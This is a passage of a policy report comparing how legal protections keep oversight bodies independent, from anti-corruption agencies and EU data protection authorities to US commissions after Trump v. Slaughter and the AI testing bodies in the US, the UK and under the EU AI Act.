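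Another advantage of weak powers is that they do less harm if a government captures the agency. A government that takes full control of a strong agency gets its wiretaps and investigators as well as its reputation. Nicola and Rohman fear that this has begun to happen in Indonesia. They describe the KPK after 2019 as lenient towards politicians in the ruling group and persistent towards those outside it. They write that its leaders insisted on pursuing some cases against outsiders although the investigators thought the evidence too weak. Their main concern is that the government may use the KPK to suppress its rivals.

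That account comes from critics of the KPK's new leadership and includes no count of cases by party, so it is stronger evidence that the agency could be used politically than that it regularly has been. The 2019 assessment had already found limited signs of political use before the law changed. The danger is real, and a rise in prosecutions would not rule it out, because an agency that serves the government can still prosecute many cases.

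### Objections to independent agencies

Independence hindered anti-corruption agencies in Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania, according to GI ACE, a research programme on corruption. Donors had wanted to keep the agencies separate from the police and the justice ministry to prevent interference. The agencies paid better and recruited university graduates, which excluded many police officers and left the agencies short of forensic experience. They investigated the same crimes as the police without sharing evidence, and their court cases suffered.

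Separating the agencies cut them off from colleagues they needed but did not protect them from presidents, who were the most likely to interfere and still appointed and dismissed the directors. In Malawi, very few directors have served a full term. Many of those who left early had angered the president or lost their posts when a new president took office.

This is a strong objection to isolation but not to political independence, and GI ACE itself recommends both joint task forces with the police and stricter rules on dismissal. A hostile government can also use the objection to justify weakening an agency. Indonesia's legislators defended their amendment partly by citing the KPK's poor coordination with the police and prosecutors, though this seemed to have done little harm to an agency that had lost one case in more than 500.

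A more fundamental objection is that anti-corruption agencies may not reduce corruption. Jenkins and colleagues reviewed the research and found little evidence of a clear link. One study they cite compared the estimated risk of corruption in 99 countries over the ten years before and after each created an agency, and found no significant improvement. This may be partly because measures of corruption barely change over time. Such averages also combine working agencies with ones that governments created for show, and many countries set up an agency where courts were too weak for it to succeed.

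A better test is whether the people who bring corruption cases are free of political control. Jenkins and colleagues describe a study of 78 countries in which prosecutors' actual independence from the executive was strongly correlated with lower perceived corruption. The proposed reason is that prosecutors who fear reprisals bring fewer cases against members of the government. Causation could run the other way, since cleaner governments have less to fear from independent prosecutors. But the contrast with the 99-country study suggests that founding an agency achieves little unless its staff can act against the people in power.

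## Court rulings and laws on data protection authorities and US commissions

Ukraine's lenders could make its government restore two anti-corruption agencies because the government needed their money. A court can also protect an oversight body if the law requires the body to be independent and the government obeys the court. The European Union (EU) requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority, and a court that no single government controls enforces this requirement. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was unconstitutional.

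### "Complete independence" in the EU

A 1995 EU directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase. The first case about its meaning concerned the German states. Their governments scrutinised the authorities that supervised private companies, and could influence, cancel or replace those authorities' decisions. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies, and that the scrutiny merely kept them within the law.

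In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the EU held that "complete" independence ruled out any direct or indirect outside influence on an authority's decisions, including the government's. The court reasoned that a state government might not be neutral even about how private companies handled data. It might be a partner in a company's project, want access to the company's databases for tax or police work, or favour a company that mattered to the local economy. A government with a national AI company to protect would also have this last motive.

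The European Commission, which brought the case, did not have to prove that any German state had interfered. The risk of political influence alone was enough, because an authority that knows what its superiors prefer may comply without being ordered to. The judges called this "prior compliance". Data on the departures of agency heads cannot detect it. A court does not need to observe pressure if it forbids the arrangements that make pressure possible. But the ruling does not show how often German authorities had given way, or whether they decided differently afterwards.

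Austrian law protected the members of its data protection authority from instructions. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court held that this was necessary but not sufficient for complete independence. The member who managed the authority's daily business was a federal official, in practice always from the Federal Chancellery (the head of government's office), where a superior assessed the official's work for promotion. The authority's staff were also Chancellery officials, and the chancellor had a right to information about all aspects of the authority's work at any time. By the same reasoning, an AI testing centre staffed by a ministry's own officials would not be completely independent, even if the minister never gave it an order.

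### Hungary's early removal of its commissioner

In the Hungarian case, the government got rid of the data protection commissioner, András Jóri. Parliament had elected him in September 2008 for six years. Parliament could remove him early only on narrow grounds, such as long incapacity or a false declaration of assets, and only by a two-thirds vote. Jóri investigated the government's use of data and clashed with it over a 2011 questionnaire to citizens, the Social Consultation. He also sued several governing politicians for defamation. A page on the Hungarian government's website, *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*, reports that he lost one of these cases on appeal.

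Parliament adopted a new constitution with a transitional provision that ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011. The government never tried to show that he had done anything that justified removal. A new authority took over his work the next day. The president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years, on the prime minister's proposal.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary told the Court of Justice of the EU that it had changed its model of supervision, which member states are free to do, and that Jóri had not wanted to run the new authority. The Court accepted that a state may redesign its authority but held that it must let the person in charge finish the term. Otherwise, every commissioner would work under the threat of being removed through a reorganisation. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and Hungary could have made transitional arrangements for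 Jóri. The Court also held that a state cannot use its own constitution to justify breaking EU law.

The new authority, known by its Hungarian abbreviation NAIH, later undermined Hungary's argument. Its *Annual Report 2021* describes "no real break" between the commissioner's office and NAIH.

Jóri won too late to benefit much. He lost his post with 33 months of his term left, and 27 of those months had passed when the judgment came on 8 April 2014. According to *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, in the specialist newsletter Privacy Laws & Business, the ruling implied that he should be reinstated. But in this kind of case the Court only declares that a state has broken the law, and the state must then work out how to comply. Hungary argued that it could not restore Jóri without cutting short Péterfalvi's term, which would repeat the offence. Péterfalvi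 stayed, and Bendik and Péterfalvi's *Janus nyomában* (2025) still lists him as president of the authority.

The Commission had more success in changing the rules on future dismissals. In January 2012 it objected that the new law gave too many grounds for dismissing the authority's head, and Hungary amended the law that April, before the case reached the Court. The amendment made the new authority more independent in law, but the first head it protected was one the government had chosen.

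The Court can act faster by ordering a state to suspend a measure while a case is pending, as it did in October 2018 after Poland forced Supreme Court judges into early retirement. Poland reinstated them within weeks. The Hungarian judgment mentions no request for such an order, although local rights groups had given early warning. In December 2011, the *Letter to Viviane Reding* (2011) from the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) and its allies warned the EU's justice commissioner about a wider pattern. Hungary had also replaced the heads or members of its National Election Committee and its broadcasting regulator before their terms ended, mostly by changing the law. The data protection directive gave the Commission no way to defend those bodies.

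### Where the EU guarantee is weak

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, turned much of this case law into detailed rules. An authority must be free of outside influence and choose its own staff. It must also have a separate annual budget, which the Austrian ruling had not required. Governments must give it the money, people and equipment it needs.

Many data protection authorities say governments have not given them enough resources. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed authorities' staff for *GDPR in practice* (2024), and the overwhelming majority said their resources were inadequate. In 2023, 20 authorities reported too little funding. Budgets had risen in almost every country, but so had workloads. One official said complaints had grown by 80% in two years and would probably exceed 20,000. The GDPR obliges authorities to respond to every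 complaint, even a trivial one, and staff of two authorities said they could not keep up.

Legislatures have also given the authorities new duties without funding to match, such as overseeing a database of travellers' biometric data, and the interviewees expected the EU's AI Act to add more duties. An authority busy with routine complaints has less time for a difficult investigation of a ministry, so a government can benefit from the shortage even if it did not plan it.

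The interviews show how hard this part of the guarantee is to enforce. Jóri's term had a fixed end date, so the Court could easily see that Hungary had cut it short, but there is no similar test for whether a budget has fallen below what an authority needs. The interviews do not show that governments underfund authorities to silence them, and agency staff have a reason to ask for more money.

Appointments are another weak point, as a dispute in Ireland shows. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the EU's lead privacy regulator for Meta, Google and Apple. In 2025 the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three commissioners. *The EU must safeguard the independence of data protection authorities* (2025), an open letter from the digital rights network EDRi and 40 other organisations, asked the European Commission to assess whether she could be independent. According to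 the letter, she worked for Meta until August 2024. The European Commission publicly replied that member states choose their own authorities and that it had no power over such appointments.

The letter contains no evidence that the new commissioner has favoured Meta. The GDPR requires a transparent appointment procedure and bars commissioners from incompatible work while in office, but it does not bar former employees of regulated companies from becoming commissioners. Some knowledge of the industry is useful, and a strict ban would shrink an already small pool of experts. This problem would be worse for an AI regulator, because so many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

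The European Data Protection Supervisor checks EU institutions, including the European Commission, yet the Commission draws up the shortlist for the job. The Computer Weekly opinion article *Protecting your data in the EU means protecting an independent authority* reports that academics complained the process might have favoured a candidate who had managed the Commission's own data transfers unit. It concedes that the procedure may have been lawful.

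### Africa and Mexico

Many data protection authorities outside the EU lack basic legal protections. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* examined laws and draft laws in 36 countries as of June 2023. Only 16 (44%, though the article gives 46%) provided for an authority that was neither part of another public body nor under its instructions. Eleven countries protected the authority's head against undue removal, eleven did not, and the law was unclear in the other fourteen. These figures don't measure how independent the authorities are in practice.

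Mexico's National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Protection of Personal Data (INAI) had much stronger formal protection because the constitution made it autonomous. The government and its allies in the Senate first weakened it by leaving seats vacant. From April 2023 it had only four of its seven commissioners, one short of a quorum, and it could not meet until the Supreme Court let the four proceed that August.

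The governing coalition abolished the institute through a constitutional amendment published in December 2024. Supporters argued that this would save money and remove duplication. In March 2025 a ministry under the president, the Secretariat for Anti-Corruption and Good Government, took over the institute's data protection work, including supervision of the state's own use of personal data.

In 2018, Mexico promised its data protection supervisors "complete independence" by joining a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The EU directive contains the same words, but no court enforces the treaty against Mexico. Hungary and Mexico both removed a troublesome supervisor by changing their constitutions. Only Hungary had to defend itself before outside judges, but neither supervisor came back.

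### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, the main threat to removal protection came from the Supreme Court. The FTC has five seats, and no more than three of its members may belong to one party. After its Democratic chair resigned in early 2025, it had two members from each party. In March, President Trump dismissed both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on a precedent about the FTC.

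In that case, *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had upheld the FTC's removal protection after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey. It reasoned that the agency's work was more like a legislature's and a court's than the executive's. Congress later created many other commissions with similar protection. Humphrey died before the ruling, so only his heirs could collect his pay.

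On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for large penalties. The majority considered these powers plainly executive and concluded that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing the commissioners at will.

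Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, argued that the constitution does not settle the question and leaves it to Congress and the president. Congress had been creating commissions with removal protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had gone along with it. She named other agencies now likely to lose their independence, including those that regulate nuclear power, investigate chemical accidents and protect consumers from dangerous products.

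Sotomayor also argued that an agency's other safeguards depend on removal protection. Reserving seats for the minority party or setting seven-year terms means little if the president can dismiss commissioners at any time. The FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. Indices such as Gilardi's add up legal provisions as if each worked on its own. If the dissent is right, they understate the effect of losing removal protection, because long terms and balanced membership also lose much of their value.

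Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the power this gave the president. Congress had given commissions broad powers to make rules and judge cases partly because the president could not easily control them, but the president now controls those powers. This resembles the danger in Indonesia, where a government that weakened an agency's independence could take over its wiretaps. Gorsuch proposed returning the powers to Congress and the courts, but the majority did not decide whether to do so.

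The limits of the ruling are uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of its language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for ordinary civil servants, whom other precedents still protect. The majority left room for some offices that exercise no executive power. It cited an earlier decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. It also left open how the ruling applies to specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.

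### What *Trump v. Cook* left to the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court treated the US central bank differently. In August 2025, a housing official had accused Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, of mortgage fraud. Within days, President Trump announced her dismissal, becoming the first president to try to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A district court ordered that Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, and in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices refused to suspend that order.

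The law lets a president dismiss a governor only "for cause". The government argued that courts could not review the president's judgement of what counts as cause, or that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness would qualify. The Court rejected both arguments. A cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would vote with that in mind. The European judges had a similar concern about prior compliance.

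Cook won on the narrower ground that the president had not given her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. As Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) points out, the Court did not decide whether he may dismiss her after following the proper procedure. Unlike Jóri, she kept her post during the case, because a judge acted before she had to leave.

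The majority justified the exception by placing the Federal Reserve in the historical tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Those banks were largely free of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money. But *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, written by political scientists for Good Authority, argues that it is hard to find a constitutional reason to protect the Federal Reserve and not other agencies. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have let the president dismiss Cook, also thought the two decisions were inconsistent.

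A new AI regulator could not easily use the same exception. Its supporters could argue that political interference in safety tests would be as harmful as interference in setting interest rates, but they could not cite an eighteenth-century predecessor.

### The privacy board and EU–US data transfers

Even before these rulings, President Trump had disabled an oversight body that mattered to other countries. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews and reports on whether US counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, respect civil liberties. It has five seats and needs three members to act officially. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left one Republican and no quorum. The board's statute gave members six-year terms but did not expressly limit removal. A district judge ruled in May that the dismissals of two members were unlawful, but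 an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

The EU had relied on this board when it approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in July 2023. The European Commission's decision repeatedly cited the board as a check on US intelligence agencies. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. In the second case, one of the court's objections was that the US official who handled Europeans' complaints about surveillance was not independent of the executive and had no special protection against dismissal.

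The dismissals did not stop the transfers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected a challenge to the framework by a French legislator, Philippe Latombe. It judged US law and practice as they stood when the Commission approved the framework in 2023, so the 2025 dismissals from the board could not change the result. The General Court added that the Commission must keep monitoring US law and can suspend its approval if protection weakens. Latombe appealed. *Trump v. Slaughter* adds another problem, because the president can now dismiss members of the FTC at will, and the FTC enforces the promises that many US companies make under the framework.

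This is a discouraging case for the theory of credible commitment, which predicts that a government will spare a body that foreigners rely on. Thousands of companies depended on the framework, but this did not deter the president. One reason may be that the threat to suspend it was not very believable, since suspension would also hurt European companies. Governments that accept another country's AI tests could be in the same position. They would have reason to complain if that country took control of its testing body, but their own companies might suffer if they stopped accepting its results.

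### The argument from democratic accountability

Germany and the US Supreme Court's majority both raised the serious objection that independent agencies exercise public power, yet voters cannot remove their members. If ministers or presidents cannot direct an agency, voters cannot fairly blame them for what it does. Roberts argued that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Protection from the president may also just make an agency more dependent on Congress, which controls its funding.

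This argument has some historical support. Gorsuch's opinion describes Humphrey as a party loyalist with ties to the lumber industry, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Removal protection would have kept him in office against the wishes of a newly elected president. Ennser-Jedenastik's finding that governments appoint more allies to well-protected regulators suggests that Humphrey's case was not unique. Péterfalvi's long tenure in Hungary raises a similar concern, since the rules that protect a good supervisor from a bad government also prevent a new government from removing its predecessor's favourite.

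The European judges answered that an agency can be accountable without taking orders. Parliament can set the agency's powers, require public reports, and either choose its head or let the government do so. Courts can overturn unlawful decisions. Hanretty and Koop's survey of regulators suggests that accountability and legal independence are compatible. But reports and court review control an agency less directly than an election controls a president. Someone who thinks an agency's lawful choices are unwise may have to wait years for a new head.

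The objection is strong for an agency that writes rules for a whole industry and fines those who break them, because that work involves political choices, but it is weaker for one that tests a system and publishes the results. Giving the president control over tests of the administration's own systems may even reduce accountability, because voters might not hear about failures and so could not hold anyone responsible for them.

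### What each legal order can offer a new body

The EU can protect the members of an oversight body from dismissal much more firmly than the United States can, but neither offers much protection against a badly chosen head.

| Threat | EU data protection authority | US agency with executive power |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of the head | Only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for the job | At the president's will, except at the Federal Reserve |
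| Orders on a particular case | Forbidden | The president can dismiss a head who refuses |
| Abolition or redesign | Allowed, if the head can finish the term | Allowed by an act of Congress |
| Too little money | Forbidden, but hard to prove | Congress decides |
| A head close to the government or industry | Few limits on who may be appointed | The Senate must usually approve, but party balance is easy to undo |

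A new AI body in Europe would have this protection only if EU law required its independence, as the GDPR does for data protection authorities and the AI Act does in its own terms for some regulators. Without such a duty, the body could be as exposed as Hungary's election committee was. Its supporters would also need the European Commission to act quickly and ask for an interim order, because a judgment that takes two years may arrive when the official's term is nearly over.

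If Congress gives a new US AI oversight body the power to block releases or fine developers, the president will almost certainly be able to dismiss its head. Proposals for a US AI regulator made since the ruling have to account for this. Protection from removal might survive if the body only investigates and reports to Congress, though no court has yet ruled on this for an AI body.

The majority also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The legal power to make developers hand over their models might therefore be enough to bring an oversight body under presidential control. A body that tests models only with developers' consent would have a better claim to protection, but a developer could end an awkward investigation by withdrawing consent.

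## The record of AI oversight bodies now operating

The United States has a public body that tests AI models with their developers' consent. By November 2026, it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its findings and was reportedly answering to the White House. None of these changes required a vote in Congress. Britain's equivalent has no more legal protection, but it kept publishing after ministers changed its name and priorities. The European Union has written independence into its AI law, though less firmly than into its privacy law.

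### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Congress had not created it, so no law fixed its director's term, limited dismissals or required it to publish. On Gilardi's index of legal independence it would probably score zero, like ministries that regulate an industry directly. Developers took part voluntarily. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

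In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) that the change moved the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The centre was also to assess foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from foreign regulation. That September it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but it is weak evidence of whether the centre is independent, because the government welcomed it.

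The centre lost two directors in 2026. The department hired one in April and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

The public reports stopped at about the same time. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several unnamed people that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The halt is better established than the order. Congress began asking about it in August, and in November ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing.

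The government may have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Publishing federal crash-test results helps car buyers and harms nobody, whereas a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker choose a tool. That is a reason to withhold details, but it does not explain why the centre could not publish a short verdict.

The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), sometime before October. The change probably follows from an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

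### Reporting to the White House

The evidence that the White House now directs the centre comes from unnamed officials, not all of them critics. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site. A White House official had told the site that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official added that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the department hired and fired the centre's director.

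In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's account and The Information's differ on whether anyone was physically moving, but they agree on who would be in charge. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. The basic claim is probably true, since one of The Information's sources worked in the White House and defended the plan.

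Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though neither account gives an example of a changed test result. An informal reporting line is also hard for outsiders to challenge, because CAISI's staff can start taking direction from a different office after a phone call. Ukraine's parliament, by contrast, had to pass a law to put two anti-corruption agencies under the prosecutor general, and protesters could demand the law's repeal.

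Within about seven months the centre went through a dismissal, a vacancy, a halt to publication and a reported move towards closer political control. Governments have used all four against older oversight bodies. This does not prove a plan to silence the centre, since Fall may have left for personal reasons and good candidates may not want a job that the last two directors held so briefly.

### The case for working closer to the president

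Some people think closeness to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, because it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, even though the leading American developers are far larger than Britain's. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

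The argument for the move has some merit because the centre was never independent. It already answered to a cabinet secretary whose department promotes American business. If the White House cares more about security than the Commerce Department does, the move could reduce the risk of industry capture. A tester may also prevent more harm if its warnings reach the president directly than if nobody in government reads its reports.

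But this is an argument for a good adviser, whose warnings help the public only if the president acts on them. An oversight body has to be useful even when he does not. The centre could do both by briefing the White House first and publishing a version of the briefing later. As of November, it had not resumed publication and still had no permanent director.

The centre has some outside support. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although the centre tests OpenAI's models. Some members of Congress, who have less of a conflict of interest, asked about the missing reports, but the reports were still missing in November.

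### Turnover among the centre's directors

Turnover, the number of changes of head divided by the years observed, gives a rough comparison with older regulators. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, took office in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after President Trump's inauguration. With the two departures of 2026, the centre lost three directors in the 2.8 years to December 2026:

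3 ÷ 2.8 = 1.07 departures a year

The centre's rate is more than five times the average of 0.19 for West European regulators in Hanretty and Koop's study. The rate for 2026 alone would be above 2, but picking out a year because it was turbulent would be misleading.

Three departures are too few for a reliable estimate. If directors leave at random but at a steady underlying rate, three departures in 2.8 years are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 3.1 a year, at 95% confidence. The bottom of that range is barely above the European average. Leaving out the director who lasted only days, because he hardly started, lowers the estimated rate to 0.71 a year and the range to between 0.1 and 2.6, which includes the European average. The conclusion that CAISSI is unusual therefore depends on whether that appointment counts.

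Hanretty and Koop's other measure, vulnerability, is the share of changes of government that are soon followed by a change of head. CAISSI scores 1.00, the worst possible, but it has been through only one change of government, so it could only have scored zero or one. The measure also excludes both departures in 2026, because they came in the second year of the same presidency. For a body this young, the halt in publication and the reported change of managers are more informative than either rate.

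Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, even a statute might not protect the centre's next director from dismissal.

### The unpublished US framework

CAISSI's tests are part of a larger process whose rules are secret. In early August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, which implies that developers cannot really refuse to take part. Conner also lists basic questions still open in October, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

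Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the plaintiff in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access, without legislation or outside oversight. Allen also points to the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology.

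The first documents arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. They showed very little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal. The government still had to supply an index describing each record and the reason for withholding it.

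| Records | Pages | Date | Reasons for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Confidential advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming "trusted partners" | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity law, business secrets |

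The index reveals more than the blacked-out pages. The 28 messages identify partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a model, which supports Allen's claim that the government has a say in which customers get a new model first. But the names came from developers' customer lists, so the government may mostly have approved companies that the developers proposed. The earliest message predates the framework document by more than a month, which suggests officials were clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules.

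The government cited only the draft executive order as the framework's legal basis, and it withheld that order too, so outsiders cannot check the framework's legal authority. The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security. Some of the framework may well deserve protection, such as the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but it is harder to see why every line of its 60 pages would. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

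The request has at least established that a seven-page framework exists, what date officials put on it and which laws they use to keep it secret. An oversight body working under secret rules could not show the public that it had followed them. Developers likewise could not show that they had followed the voluntary safety pact that President Trump asked leading companies to join in September. He called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the results.

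The secrecy also affects other governments. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testers could lose early access to the American models that matter most to their work.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, at about the same time as its American counterpart was created. Like the American institute, it has no founding statute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants who work for a minister. That arrangement would fail the test the EU's Court of Justice applied to Austria's data protection authority. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law to make the institute an arm's-length body, meaning one with some formal distance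 from ministers, but no such law has been passed.

The UK's AI Security Institute is as weak as CAISI, its US counterpart. It cannot block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model, so it depends on agreements with the companies. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its parent department has another reason, because the department also tries to attract AI investment. In 2025 the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

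The institute has nonetheless published a good deal. Besides the joint tests with the Americans, it has released Inspect, a free software toolkit for testing models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests and reported that the institute's experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. That finding was unwelcome to developers, but the institute often reports results without naming the model. In May 2024, for example, it identified five models only by colour. Withholding names protects its access, but it also prevents readers from knowing which companies need to improve.

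The clearest political intervention came in February 2025, when the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A few days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised heavy regulation of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that ministers wanted to please Washington. A government may also legitimately decide to focus a small team on security.

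The British case offers some support for the argument that a testing body can be close to power and still publish. In 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute published the trends report later that year. The British government has also funded the institute generously, at about eight times CAISSI's budget, without giving it legal independence.

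The institute's record does not make the statute unnecessary. The institute mostly examines private companies' models, so its findings seldom embarrass ministers directly. A harder test would be a finding that a system already used in a British ministry was unsafe, or that a developer central to the government's growth plans should delay a release. Ministers changed the institute's priorities with an announcement in 2025, and they could stop its publications the same way. Van Ham and Lindberg's argument about elections applies here: a body inside a ministry can do honest work where officials and political custom restrain ministers, but it is protected only as long as those restraints last.

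### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of the three systems that requires independence by law. Under Article 70, each member state must name at least one "market surveillance authority", which checks AI systems in use and on sale, and at least one "notifying authority", which approves the organisations that certify them. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them adequate money, equipment and expert staff, and report to the European Commission every two years on whether these are sufficient.

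The privacy rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) go much further.

| | Data protection authority under the GDPR | AI authority under Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Complete independence" | "Independently, impartially and without bias" |
| Instructions from ministers | Forbidden | No express ban |
| Head's term of office | At least four years | No rule |
| Dismissal of the head | Only for serious misconduct or loss of qualifications | No rule |
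| Budget | Separate and public | Adequate resources |

The wording of Article 70 comes from EU product safety law, where the authority that checks toys or machinery is often a ministry or an agency under one. A government could therefore argue that "independently" means independent of the companies being regulated, and that ministers may still give the authority directions. Germany made that argument about its privacy authorities in 2010 and lost, but the judges relied heavily on the word "complete", which Article 70 lacks. Until the Court of Justice rules on Article 70's wording, nobody can be sure how much ministerial direction it forbids.

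The Act is stricter about the systems that governments have most reason to hide. A member state must appoint its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same standard of independence, to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. An authority supervising a police force's face recognition should therefore have nearly all the protection in the middle column. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government may be tempted to describe a system that way to avoid oversight.

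Some governments have used the freedom Article 70 leaves them to choose bodies tied to the executive. In its AI law of September 2025, Italy designated its digital agency and its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister's office. Spain created a new agency attached to its digital ministry. Thirty-four civil society groups have protested in a joint letter against designating authorities that depend on the government.

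Poland planned a new commission to supervise AI and left the country's data protection authority out of it. That authority has Poland's strongest guarantee of independence from ministers, because the European Commission can take Poland to court if the government interferes with it. The new AI commission would start with no reputation and, outside the sensitive fields, with only the vaguer guarantee of independence in Article 70 of the EU AI Act.

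Governments can have good reasons for choosing a body other than the data protection authority. Data protection authorities already say they cannot keep up with complaints, and they know more about personal data than about the safety of industrial robots. Italy's cybersecurity agency may have better engineers. But a government could get both kinds of expertise by giving the technical work to a specialist agency and letting the data protection authority supervise the state's own systems. Choosing an agency that depends on the government is therefore most suspicious when that agency supervises ministries as well as companies.

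Many EU member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. These bodies are so new that departures of their heads, expert ratings and case records provide almost no evidence yet of how they behave. The evidence so far mostly concerns the laws that govern them.

### The EU's AI Office

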